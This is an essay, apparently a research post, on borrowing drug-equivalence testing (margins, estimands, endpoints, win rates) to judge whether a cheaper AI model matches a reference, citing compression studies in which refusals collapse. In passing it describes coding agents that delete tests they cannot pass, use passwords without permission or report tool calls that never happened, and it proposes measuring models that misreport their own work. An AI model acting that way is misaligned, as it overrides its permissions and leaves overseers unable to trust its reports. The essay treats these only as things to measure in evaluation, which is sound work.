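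Nobody can calculate the remaining margin, M2, from test scores alone. The EMA expects companies to relate it to outcomes that matter to patients, to cite earlier trials in which experts judged a difference of that size irrelevant, and to consult specialists or patients where there is little such evidence. It also expects the margin to be smaller than both the smallest difference that patients would consider important and the improvement that a trial of a better drug would be designed to detect.

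AI researchers could apply that last test to their own papers. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* puts a 2.4-point lead on a set of mathematics benchmarks in bold. If that gain is worth advertising, an equal loss is too large to ignore, so the margin on those benchmarks should be less than 2.4 points. It may need to be even smaller if the developer plans to use each candidate as the reference for the next one, since the losses can add up.

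### Three ways to get a margin wrong

Sometimes no trial a drug company can afford would rule out a difference that matters. The EMA says that the company should then admit this, and not choose an "arbitrary achievable margin" that the trial can meet. AI developers face the same temptation with small benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally accurate overall, but on a tenth of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions one is right and the other wrong. The smallest margin that gives a 90 percent chance of showing equivalence is then about 7.4 points. On a 30-problem AIME test where the models differ in this way on a fifth of the problems, it is about 27 points. Neither margin is based on how much accuracy users can lose before it matters to them. The developer can collect more questions or report that the benchmark is too small to show equivalence within an acceptable margin.

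Another mistake is to allow a wider margin because the candidate costs less. The EMA does not let companies widen a margin in return for an advantage that they expect the new drug to have, such as fewer side effects. It applies this rule even when the advantage is known in advance, as when a drug is easier to take. By the same reasoning, the savings on a training run don't justify a wider margin, even though they are known in advance.

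I would put the reason this way for models: the developer saves the money, while the users get the worse answers.

A margin that already includes the savings also hides the trade-off from readers who would weigh it differently. The EMA lets regulators count a real advantage later, when they weigh benefits against risks, and advises companies to test for it separately. A developer can likewise report that the candidate clearly beats the starting model, trails the reference by at most 8 points and costs a tenth as much to train. These results may make the candidate a very good bargain, but they don't show that it is equivalent to the reference.

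The EMA also strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the data are in, because the company can hardly prove that the results did not influence the choice. This often happens when a trial fails to show that a new drug is better and the company tries to present it as evidence that the drug is no worse. Calling a machine-learning method "competitive" after it fails to beat its rival is much the same. Developers usually watch benchmark scores throughout training, so to fix a margin in advance in any useful sense, they need test prompts that they have not yet run on the candidate.

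### Rare failures need ratios

The margins so far have been additive, meaning the candidate's rate may differ from the reference's by up to a fixed number of percentage points. This works badly for rare behaviors. If the reference fails on 0.5 percent of prompts, a margin of 2 points allows the candidate to fail on 2.5 percent, five times as often. Over ten million such prompts, the candidate could fail 250,000 times, compared with 50,000 for the reference.

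A ratio margin instead limits the factor by which failures may rise. The table compares a margin of 2 points with a ratio margin of 1.25, which allows at most a quarter more failures.

| Reference's failure rate | Limit with a 2-point margin | Increase that this allows | Limit with a ratio margin of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 times | 25% |
| 5% | 7% | 1.4 times | 6.25% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 times | 0.625% |
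| 0.01% | 2.01% | 201 times | 0.0125% |

For common failures the ratio margin is the looser of the two, so a developer may want to impose both. The ratio must also compare failure rates. If a refusal rate drops from 99.5 to 97.5 percent, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.98, but the model answers five times as many harmful requests. The 80 percent lower limit for generic drugs would let the refusal rate fall from 99.5 to 79.6 percent. If the reference has never failed, the ratio is undefined, so the developer has to set an absolute ceiling on the failure rate.

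Testing a ratio is no harder than testing a difference. The statistician takes logarithms, as in a bioequivalence study, and the margin becomes $\ln 1.25$. For rare failures, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_C} + \frac{1}{x_R}}$$

where $x_C$ and $x_R$ are the numbers of failures by the candidate and the reference. The precision depends on how many failures the study observes, and hardly at all on how many prompts it took to find them.

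*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used a ratio margin to compare a cheaper, AI-supported procedure for breast cancer screening with the established one. Nearly 106,000 women had mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one reader. The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. The AI-supported procedure would count as non-inferior if it raised the rate of these cancers by less than 20 percent.

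The AI group had 82 interval cancers, or 1.55 per thousand women, and the other group had 93, or 1.76 per thousand. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore succeeded narrowly, and would have failed with a 15 percent margin. An ordinary significance test found no difference between the groups, but that alone would not have established non-inferiority. The trial did not show equivalence in both directions, because the data are compatible with a drop of a third in interval cancers. Such a drop would be welcome, so a test of non-inferiority was enough.

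In absolute terms, the 20 percent margin is about 0.35 cancers per thousand women. A margin of 1 percentage point, which would be strict for a language benchmark, would have allowed interval cancers to rise almost sevenfold.

### Noisy scores and narrow limits

Some drugs behave so erratically that one person's blood levels can differ by a third or more between two identical doses. A small study could easily fail to show that such a drug is equivalent to itself. For these highly variable drugs, the FDA allows reference scaling. Volunteers take the reference product at least twice, which shows how much it varies within one person. If the standard deviation on the log scale, $\sigma_R$, is at least 0.294 (roughly 30 percent), the limits for the ratio of the two products widen to

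$$\exp(\pm\, 0.893\, \sigma_R)$$

At a variability of 50 percent, the limits widen from 80–125 percent to about 66–152 percent. The observed average ratio must still lie between 80 and 125 percent. The argument for the wider limits is that patients already experience large swings from dose to dose, so a modest shift in the average is unlikely to hurt them.

The margin for a style score could also be scaled to the variation in the reference's answers. If its answers to the same prompt vary by a point on a ten-point friendliness scale, users would hardly notice a shift of a tenth of a point in the average. But the variation has to come from the model. If an inconsistent judge gives the same answer different scores, users never experience that variation, and scaling the margin to it would allow a wider margin for a worse judge. The developer can estimate the judge's variance by having the judge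 score the same answers twice, then subtract that variance from the total. If the total variance is 1 and the judge accounts for 0.75 of it, the remaining standard deviation is 0.5, and the scaled margin is half as wide as it would be without the correction.

Regulators instead tighten the limits for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose can poison the patient or make the treatment fail. Phenytoin, the epilepsy drug whose new filler poisoned patients, is one of them. European regulators set the limits at 90.00 to 111.11 percent. The FDA scales them to how much the drug varies within a person, so they are about 90 to 111 percent for a drug that varies by 10 percent and about 95 to 105 percent for one that varies by 5 percent. The FDA also requires that the product pass the usual test of 80 to 125 percent and that it not be much more variable than the reference.

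Catastrophic behaviors, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, require this stricter approach. A reference that refuses every time has no variation, so a margin scaled to that variation shrinks to zero, and in practice the developer needs a very low absolute ceiling. The check on variability also applies here. A candidate that complies with one dangerous request every time and refuses 999 others has the same average compliance rate as one that complies with each request once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who finds the request that works on the first candidate can use it repeatedly.

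### The margins that AI researchers choose

Equivalence tests are still uncommon in machine learning, and the papers that use them justify their margins in very different ways. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari et al., 2026), 47 people rated how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's answer. Two chatbots did much better than the rest, and the researchers tested whether the other eight were equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared small language models that send each word to a few of many subnetworks, to see whether it matters how the subnetworks are chosen. The table also includes two papers whose results were discussed earlier.

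| Paper | Endpoint | Margin | Basis for the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aledhari and colleagues | distance from the expert's answer, 0 to 100 | 5 points | a tenth or so of the gap to the two best models | all 28 pairs pass |
| *NOLLI* | puzzle accuracy in English and Korean | 10 points | half the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands | all 12 models pass |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | prediction loss | 0.03 | about one point of perplexity | all 10 pairs pass |
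| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* | listeners' ratings, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | stricter than half a standard deviation (0.44) | the one pair passes |

Aledhari and colleagues justify their 5-point margin with an argument similar to the preserved fraction. They argue that 5 points is negligible beside the gap between the two groups of chatbots, which they put at 30 to 48 points across subjects. In their own results, however, the gap is only 19 points for professional knowledge. A difference can also be much smaller than this gap and still matter. A better yardstick is the study's 0.5-point difference between ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which ran the same underlying model, GPT-5.2. With a margin of 3 points, 24 of the 28 pairs still passed.

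Another problem is that the version of the test the paper describes treats the two chatbots' scores as unrelated samples. Going by the paper's published confidence intervals, this version would give a 90 percent interval of about −1 to 7 points for the difference between Llama and ChatGPT, which does not fit within the margin. A paired analysis, which accounts for both chatbots having scored poorly on the same questions, would give roughly 1.5 to 4 points and pass.

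The 10-point margin in *NOLLI* comes from how it set puzzle difficulty. It adjusted each puzzle generator until one particular model solved about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the puzzles, give or take 10 points. The margin therefore reflects how finely the benchmark measures difficulty, not how much worse the results can acceptably be for a Korean speaker. One of the weaker models solved only 14.7 percent of the translated puzzles in English, so a 10-point loss would remove about two thirds of its successes.

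Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, is the exponential of the loss, so a fixed margin in loss is a fixed ratio in perplexity. Ternovtsii and Bilak's margin of 0.03 in loss allows a 3 percent change in perplexity, or about one point at their models' level of 34. The largest difference in loss among the five routing methods was 0.023, so with a margin of 0.02 they would not all have counted as equivalent. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared three of the methods on three tests of common sense and science, with a margin of 2 percentage points, and only one of the nine comparisons showed equivalence. The method with the best perplexity had the worst accuracy on two of the tests. This is weak evidence, because such small models do little better than guess on these questions, but it suggests that a tight margin on one endpoint may not ensure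 equivalence on another.

The audio study uses half a standard deviation as a rule of thumb for a difference large enough to matter in practice. The EMA expects a margin to be smaller than such a difference, so the study's margin of 0.25 being stricter than the rule does not show that it is strict enough. The rule also scales the margin to the spread of the ratings, so inconsistent listeners make the margin wider. The study turned to the equivalence test after an ordinary test had found no significant difference ($p = 0.095$). The interval reached 0.229, so the equivalence test would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

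None of these reasons is based on what a user would lose if the difference were as large as the margin. A developer could give a reason of that kind by converting the margin into extra wrong answers per thousand questions, or by asking users how large the difference would have to be before they preferred the reference model.

### Should there be a fixed margin at all?

Because good reasons for a particular margin are so hard to find, researchers could instead report the smallest margin that the data support, as Koobs and Koning (2026) propose in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. For a win rate of 48 percent, that margin would be 7.8 percentage points with 200 comparisons and 3.5 with 3,000.

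Their case rests on what people do with the result. Let $\mu$ be the size of the true difference and $\hat\Delta$ the reported margin, calculated so that $\mu$ is below it with 95 percent probability. Let $L_\mu(d)$ be the harm that follows from a decision $d$, and suppose that it never falls as the difference grows. Then, whatever decision someone makes after seeing the data,

$$P\big(L_\mu(d) \le L_{\hat\Delta}(d)\big) \ge 95\%$$

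One can calculate the harm as if the difference were $\hat\Delta$ and be fairly sure that the true harm is no greater. If a study puts an upper bound of 0.3 points on the rise in a model's failure rate, a company that handles a million requests a day can plan for at most 3,000 extra failures a day and weigh them against the savings. If the study reported only that the model passed at a margin of 2 points, the company could plan only for fewer than 20,000. Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is enough when the harm depends only on which side of the margin the difference falls. But they suspect that this is rare, because otherwise people would not find margins so hard to choose.

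Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this approach to test whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computations. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored about 50.07. Instead of choosing a margin, Ferrara calculated the smallest one that would pass, which was under 0.15 percentage points. Hardly anyone would ask for a stricter margin than that. The method helps less when the smallest passing margin is 4 points, because the researcher must then decide whether to call that equivalence.

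The EMA wants conclusions to be based on the margin in the study plan, not on the observed interval. It regards drawing a conclusion from the interval as running a series of tests with smaller and smaller margins, which can raise the risk of false conclusions when a trial also tests secondary endpoints. Other critics, whom Koobs and Koning quote, object that the smallest passing margin is chosen because it passes, so it cannot count as a successful test. In an exact repeat of the study, that margin would pass only about half the time.

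Koobs and Koning reply that they are not offering a test, so its error rate is irrelevant. They do require the researcher to choose the confidence level in advance, because someone who calculates margins at many levels and then picks the most attractive combination loses the guarantee. To let researchers choose after seeing the results, they use e-values, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, a value of 20 or more occurs at most 5 percent of the time. Researchers can also multiply e-values from independent studies, which would let several laboratories pool their comparisons of the same two models.

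The two sides disagree less than it seems, since the EMA also requires companies to publish the confidence interval, from which anyone can read the smallest margin that the result would meet. They differ over who should draw the conclusion. Koobs and Koning have in mind a decision maker who knows how much a given difference matters. The EMA deals with companies that want a particular answer, as does a developer who claims parity for its own cheaper recipe. Under the EU's Code, that claim can also let the developer skip outside evaluations. If any margin were acceptable, every developer could choose one wide enough to support the claim.

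A developer can satisfy both by fixing a margin in advance and also publishing the smallest margin that the data support. If the fixed margin is 2 points and the smallest supported margin is 3.5, readers learn that the loss might be as large as 3.5 points, and the developer cannot call the models equivalent.

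## Which behaviors must be compared?

Each margin applies to a single endpoint, and two models that match on one endpoint can differ on another. In Ivison and colleagues' study, for example, PPO and DPO were close on average but differed widely on safety after training on one of the datasets.

An endpoint can support a claim of equivalence only if it is relevant to the use for which the candidate would replace the reference, the developer defines it before the study, and it is sensitive to the differences that matter. The EMA says a company should use the most clinically relevant endpoint to show that a drug beats a placebo, but to show that two drugs are equivalent, it needs an endpoint that is sensitive to any difference between them, even if another endpoint is more relevant. The EMA generally considers a measurement on a scale more sensitive than a yes-or-no outcome, and it tells companies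 not to convert scale measurements into yes-or-no outcomes.

A benchmark can hide a large loss of ability if the original model scores only slightly above chance on it. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared ways of compressing language models, including pruning, which deletes weights. Deleting half the weights of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters cut its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.8 to 19.5 percent, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell only from 33.3 to 23.3 percent. Guessing among the four options on GPQA Diamond scores 25 percent, so the original model was only about 8 points above chance. The study reports results as a share of the original score. By that measure, the pruned model kept 70 percent of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, although it did no better than chance.

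### Defining an endpoint

"Accuracy" and "refusal rate" are names that leave most of the decisions open. Drug regulators ask for an estimand, a precise description of the effect that a trial will estimate. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) builds it from the treatments, the population, the variable, a summary and a rule for complications. Here is an example for a company that wants to put a cheaper model behind its customer-support assistant:

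| Part | Choice for this endpoint |
|---|---|
| Treatments | the candidate and the reference, each with the instructions, sampling settings and software that customers will get |
| Population | customers' opening questions in English, drawn at random from a month that began after training ended |
| Variable | whether an answer is correct and complete, according to support staff who do not know which model wrote it |
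| Summary | the difference between the two models' success rates, in percentage points |
| Complications | see the rules below |

The software belongs in the table because it can change the result by itself. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language model in six Python implementations on five business tasks, such as extracting data from invoices and writing database queries. Three implementations averaged quality scores between 0.91 and 0.94, and the other three scored much lower. A developer who tests the candidate in one implementation and the reference in another may mistake a difference between the implementations for a difference between the models.

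The complications are what the FDA calls intercurrent events: a patient stops taking the drug, needs an additional one, or dies. The guidance describes five ways to deal with them, and three carry over easily to language models. A researcher can count the event as a failure, ignore it and use whatever outcome follows, or ask what would have happened without it. For the support assistant, the company could adopt these rules:

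- A refusal counts as a failure, because the customer asked an ordinary question and got no answer.
- A truncated answer counts as a failure if customers face the same length limit. If only the test has that limit, the company raises it and reruns both models on all the questions.
- An unparseable output, one that the software cannot read, counts as a failure if the product depends on that software. If customers read the text themselves, the staff grade it as it stands.
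- A server outage has nothing to do with either model. It leaves missing data, and the company repeats the question.

These rules can decide the outcome. Suppose the company asks each model 1,000 questions. The reference gives 900 correct answers, 80 wrong ones and 20 refusals or unusable outputs. The candidate gives 810, 70 and 120. If the company drops the refusals and unusable outputs, the reference scores 900 out of 980, or 91.8 percent, and the candidate scores 810 out of 880, or 92.0 percent. If it counts them as failures, the scores are 90 and 81 percent. The FDA warns against the first kind of comparison because the patients who get through a trial without complications on one drug may differ from those who do so on the other. Similarly, if a model refuses the hard questions, dropping its refusals leaves it with an easier test.

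Shapiro and colleagues keep failed calls in the denominator and score parseable output separately from correct output. The separate scores were useful because many outputs had the right format but the wrong content, especially in data extraction and questions about company policy. The EMA notes that in an equivalence trial, a difference in how often complications occur can itself be a sign that the treatments differ. The support company should therefore publish the rates of unusable output, 2 and 12 percent, alongside the success rates.

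Help from outside the model can also hide a difference. The EMA describes trials in which patients on the weaker drug take more of another medicine, so both groups end up in about equal health. Similarly, if the software retries whenever an output fails, a candidate that needs three attempts can match a reference that needs one. A separate filter that blocks dangerous answers can also make a candidate that produces more of them look as safe as the reference. The company may include retries and filters if its claim is about the whole product, but a claim about the models requires a comparison without them.

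Some of these rules have to change for harmful requests. An unreadable output is a failure on an ordinary request, but counting it as a success on a request for malware would make a broken model look safe. Sorting the outputs into refusals, harmful answers and outputs that are neither avoids this problem. A truncated answer counts as harmful if it gives the harmful information before breaking off.

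### Can quality stand in for safety?

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a developer can skip safety tests, which take time and money, and assume that a cheaper model is still safe because it still writes good answers. The study ran the same quality and safety tests on 51 combinations of a model and a number format, made from six models in four families. The quality tests measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer in meaning (BERTScore) and in wording (ROUGE-L), and how coherent it was. The safety tests measured refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), truthfulness and social bias.

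Kadadekar looked for cases in which quality rose, or fell by no more than 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine cases qualified, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits, BERTScore rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the nine came from just 11 models compressed with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. A developer could not correct for the problem with a formula, because every pair of quality and safety measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

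Examining the models' internals did not help either. Other researchers have linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations, and that direction was almost unchanged in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ models, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

A single researcher ran this study on small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Language models did the safety grading. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90 percent of 11,470 items, and all nine cases held under its grading, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. Kadadekar did not run formal equivalence tests, though a drop of 68 points is large enough that one is hardly necessary. The quality measures are a more serious limitation. Compression is unlikely to have made a tiny model 8 points better, so BERTScore was probably measuring something other than usefulness. The study is good evidence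 against using measures of text similarity as a safety check, but it doesn't show whether a careful test of helpfulness would have caught some of these models.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested a different kind of compression on 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a cache to avoid repeating calculations, and the researchers stored that cache in fewer bits. With a 4-bit cache, the perplexity of Mistral-7B rose by only 3 percent, but the model complied with 15.2 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Conversely, the perplexity of a Llama model with a 3-bit cache rose to 31, but the model lost only 1.7 percent of its refusals. The researchers' explanation is that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations that carry little of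 the total signal. Noise can disrupt those directions without much effect on perplexity, which averages over everything the model does.

In UniComp, von Rad and colleagues looked for the same relationship across 17 compressed versions of two base models, using more than 40 datasets. Versions that kept more of their performance also tended to keep more of their truthfulness, robustness and ethics, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90, but the correlation for safety was −0.04. After GPTQ compression, the Llama model kept 99.9 percent of its score on knowledge questions but only 84 percent of its safety score. The pruned Llama model that scored at chance on GPQA Diamond kept all of its safety score.

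The contrast between truthfulness and safety is informative, but the correlation for safety is very imprecise. With 17 points, the 95 percent interval around −0.04 runs from about −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate correlation could exist, though a developer could not rely on a moderate correlation to predict the safety of any one model. The correlation may also be low partly because badly damaged models are too incapable to give harmful help, the same problem as with unreadable outputs.

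UniComp's safety score is also a weak endpoint because it averages resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests with a measure of over-refusal (refusing safe requests that merely sound dangerous). A model can get worse at one and better at another without changing the average. It can also get worse at both kinds of refusal at once. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou cut the cache of one model, Yi-9B, to 2 bits, its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2 to 85 percent, and it complied with 55 percent of the unsafe requests it had refused before. Harmful compliance and over-refusal therefore need separate endpoints.

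All this evidence concerns compression, which is not intended to change how a model refuses. Because a new alignment recipe is intended to change refusals, there is even less reason to infer the resulting model's safety from its quality.

### When the total is right and the timing is wrong

Drug regulators have had trouble with endpoints too. Concerta, a tablet for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, releases its drug, methylphenidate, gradually over the day. The FDA approved a generic version from Mallinckrodt in December 2012 (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Proposes to Withdraw Two Generic Versions of ADHD Drug Concerta*). It also approved one from Kudco. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets* describes later reports that the generics were not working.

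In 2014 the FDA concluded that two generic versions of Concerta might release the drug too slowly in some people between 7 and 12 hours after the dose. Doctors could still prescribe the generics, but the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them automatically for Concerta (CPHI Online, *FDA Concerns About Therapeutic Equivalence with Two Generic Versions of Concerta Tablets*).

The two usual measurements, total exposure and peak level, give little information about timing. Suppose Concerta delivers 15 units of exposure in the first 3 hours, 35 between hours 3 and 7, 35 between hours 7 and 12, and 15 after that. A generic that delivers 18, 42, 25 and 15 units over the same periods has the same total of 100, and its peak could easily lie within the usual limits. But it delivers only 71 percent as much as Concerta between hours 7 and 12. A child who took it at breakfast might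 do well in the morning and badly in the afternoon.

To fix this, the FDA measured exposure separately for those periods. It had already proposed such partial measures for generic versions of Ritalin LA, another long-acting form of methylphenidate, as Karst (2011) reported in *FDA Proposes to Depart From Conventional Bioequivalence Metrics* a year before Mallinckrodt's approval. Using these measures, the agency found in 2016 that Mallinckrodt's product did not match Concerta's exposure from hour 7 to hour 12, according to Citeline's *FDA Pushing Forward With Withdrawal Of Two Concerta Generics*. The FDA proposed to withdraw both approvals that October. The poor choice of endpoint was still being corrected almost ten years later, when the agency granted a hearing in August 2026 on the former Kudco product, now Lannett's, according to Craven (2026) in *Recon*.

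*Criteria to Decide Whether pAUCs Are Appropriate BE Metrics* (DiLiberti, 2025) criticizes the partial measures because each one is just an average over its period. In one pair of measured curves, the shapes were quite different but the partial exposures differed by less than 7 percent. In another pair, the partial exposures differed by more than 56 percent because of a short delay that probably made no difference to patients. DiLiberti would directly measure when the drug level crosses a threshold, since what matters is when the effect starts and stops. DiLiberti consults for drug companies, which may have a financial interest in these rules, but the argument is sound. Splitting a total into parts helps only if the parts correspond to something users notice.

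Scoring an AI agent only on its final result is much like measuring only total exposure. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Two coding agents may both complete 70 percent of their tasks, while one of them sometimes deletes a test it cannot pass or uses a password without permission. Shapiro and colleagues point to research that scores the whole sequence of an agent's actions. In one study they cite, checking tool-use records changed the ranking of the models and showed that some reported tool calls had never happened. A developer who wants to replace one agent with another should therefore set endpoints for what the agent does along the way, such as the share of tasks in which it exceeds its permissions.

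Long conversations need separate scores for early and late turns, similar to the FDA's partial measures. A model that gives in to pressure in 2 percent of the first ten turns and 10 percent of the next ten has the same average as a model that gives in 6 percent of the time throughout. Single-prompt tests would miss this difference, and they can overstate or understate changes in multi-turn behavior. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals of single requests but none in Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's multi-turn scenarios. A Qwen model lost 75 percent of its refusals in those scenarios.

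### Several endpoints at once

A realistic claim of equivalence will need several endpoints. A judge's overall preference between answers cannot replace them because it mixes many behaviors together. If the candidate must pass on every endpoint, the developer can test each one at the usual 5 percent level without correcting for multiple comparisons, but this requirement lowers the chance that a truly equivalent model passes.

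With five independent endpoints and a 90 percent chance of passing each, an equivalent candidate passes all five only 59 percent of the time. To bring that back to 90 percent, the chance on each endpoint has to be

$$0.9^{1/5} \approx 97.9\%$$

which takes about 45 percent more prompts per endpoint if the models are truly tied. In practice a model that does well on one endpoint often does well on another, so the loss of power may be smaller.

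The following results are invented. Differences are the candidate's rate minus the reference's, in percentage points, with 90 percent intervals. The reference complies with 4 percent of harmful requests, so the 1-point margin on that endpoint allows a relative increase of up to 25 percent.

| Endpoint | What the developer counts | Margin | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | acceptable answers to ordinary requests | 2 | −0.6 (−1.7 to +0.5) | equivalent |
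| Harmful compliance | usable help with harmful requests | 1 | +0.2 (−0.4 to +0.8) | equivalent |
| Over-refusal | refusals of safe requests | 2 | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.6) | equivalent |
| Sycophancy | correct answers that the model abandons when a user objects | 2 | +0.9 (−0.1 to +1.9) | equivalent |
| Honesty about its own work | tasks on which the model reports work that it did not do | 2 | +1.6 (−0.4 to +3.6) | inconclusive |

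The developer cannot call this candidate equivalent to the reference. The last result does not show that the candidate is less honest, since the interval includes zero, but the candidate might misreport its work up to 3.6 points more often. Averaging the five differences would hide this, because the average is a loss of 0.56 points (counting changes for the worse as positive), well below every margin.

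Whether the developer can still claim equivalence on the other four endpoints depends on the plan. No correction was needed when every endpoint had to pass, but a developer who instead reports whichever endpoints passed has several chances to claim equivalence wrongly. If a candidate's true difference from the reference were exactly at the margin on five independent endpoints, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 23 percent. The simplest correction is to test each endpoint at 1 percent instead of 5, which means using 98 percent intervals. With the numbers in the table, none of the five endpoints would then pass.

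A better solution is to rank the endpoints before the study and test them in that order, each at 5 percent, stopping at the first one that does not pass. The developer can then make a false claim only if the models pass the first endpoint on which they truly are not equivalent, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. If the plan listed the endpoints in the order of the table, the developer may claim equivalence on the first four, but if it listed honesty first, the developer may claim nothing. An accurate summary under the first plan would be: "Equivalent within the stated margins on helpfulness, harmful compliance, over-refusal and sycophancy; inconclusive on honesty about its own work."

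That might be enough for a company that runs a simple question-answering service, but not for one that lets the model write code unsupervised and relies on its reports. A larger study could settle the question, but the number of tasks needed depends on the true difference between the models. If they are equally honest, four times as many tasks would give a 90 percent chance of passing. If the true difference is 1.6 points, the same chance would require about 80 times as many.

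### Who chooses the endpoints?

FDA's *Bioequivalence Recommendations for CONCERTA (Methylphenidate Hydrochloride) Extended-Release Tablets* (2014) announced a document in which the FDA told manufacturers what to measure for that one product. A developer who publishes a cheaper alignment recipe usually decides alone what to measure, and has an obvious reason to prefer endpoints on which the recipe does well.

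The choice can be biased even if the developer is honest. Researchers working on a recipe run the same benchmarks repeatedly, keep the changes that raise the scores and drop the rest. Von Rad and colleagues suspect this has happened throughout the field of compression. Researchers there have long checked their methods on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and knowledge is what compressed models preserve best.

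One of their experiments shows how large the effect can be. Pruning methods use a sample of text to decide which weights to delete. When the researchers replaced the usual web text with material from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and two other benchmarks, a pruned Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9 to 55 percent. This may be a real improvement in reasoning. But a developer can also gain 18 points on an endpoint by pruning with text that resembles its questions, and the gain may not extend to what users ask.

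New test questions, written by someone else after training ends, protect against a recipe whose model has memorized the old ones. They don't help if the model has learned a narrow version of the behavior, such as refusing blunt requests in English. To detect that, the tests also have to elicit the behavior in different ways, for example by putting the same harmful request in another language or spreading it over several turns. People who rely on the reference model can suggest good endpoints because they know which failures would hurt them. Their complaints after a switch are useful too, as when reports from the public led the FDA to look again at the Concerta generics. No list made in advance will include differences that nobody has thought of, so the developer also has to search for those.

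## What does an even win rate show?

Many claims of parity rest on a win rate near 50 percent when a judge is asked which of two answers is better. This is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the judge can react to anything in an answer, including faults that nobody thought to test for.

To calculate a win rate, the developer gives both models the same $n$ prompts and shows the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Let $s_i$ be the candidate's score on prompt $i$ when its answer comes first, and $s_i'$ its score when its answer comes second. A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a tie ½. The win rate is then

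$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i+s_i'}{2}$$

Some studies drop ties instead of counting each as half a win, which makes any gap look larger. If the candidate wins 6 comparisons out of 100, loses 4 and ties the rest, its win rate is 51 percent with ties counted as half and 60 percent without them. Only the first figure is within 5 points of an even win rate, so a developer using that margin has to set the rule for ties along with it.

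The judge needs to see both orders because many judges favor an answer for its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 Guardian science articles and four models judge the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Averaging the two orders cancels this preference but also turns every such pair into a tie. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore give any two models a win rate of exactly 50 percent.

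The newest judges are less affected by the order of the answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that, for judges released in 2026, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 more verdicts than resending the same prompt did. For two older judges, the differences were 37 and 21 in 100. But one answer in each of their pairs was supposed to be better, whereas Zarei and colleagues' summaries were close in quality, as the answers of two supposedly equivalent models would be.

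If the confidence interval is narrow enough, a win rate of 50 percent shows that this judge prefers neither model overall on these prompts. It does not show that the models' answers are alike. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about medicines. The reference's answers are complete but hard to follow, while the candidate's are clear but always omit a warning about side effects. If the judge prefers the clear answer on 50 questions and the complete answer on the other 50, the win rate is 50 percent, even though the models differ in the same important way on every question.

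A win rate also ignores how much better the winning answer is. A candidate that wins 50 comparisons on phrasing and loses 50 because it recommends a dangerous dose still scores 50%. So does a candidate that wins every coding question and loses every medical one, if the test has equal numbers of each.

### Random errors make models look alike

Suppose people would prefer the candidate's answer in a share $\theta$ of comparisons, with no ties, and the judge agrees with them with probability $a$, whichever answer they prefer. The candidate wins when people prefer it and the judge is right, or when they prefer the reference and the judge is wrong. The observed win rate is therefore

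$$p = \theta a + (1-\theta)(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p - \tfrac12 = (2a-1)\left(\theta-\tfrac12\right)$$

If people prefer the candidate 60 percent of the time and the judge is right 75 percent of the time, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55 percent. The judge's errors halve the distance from 50 percent. The same happens when the candidate is worse, so a true win rate of 40 percent is measured as 45 percent.

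| Judge is right | A true 60% appears as | True win rates that a 5-point margin would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 45 to 55% |
| 85% | 57% | 43 to 57% |
| 75% | 55% | 40 to 60% |
| 60% | 52% | 25 to 75% |
| 50% | 50% | all of them |

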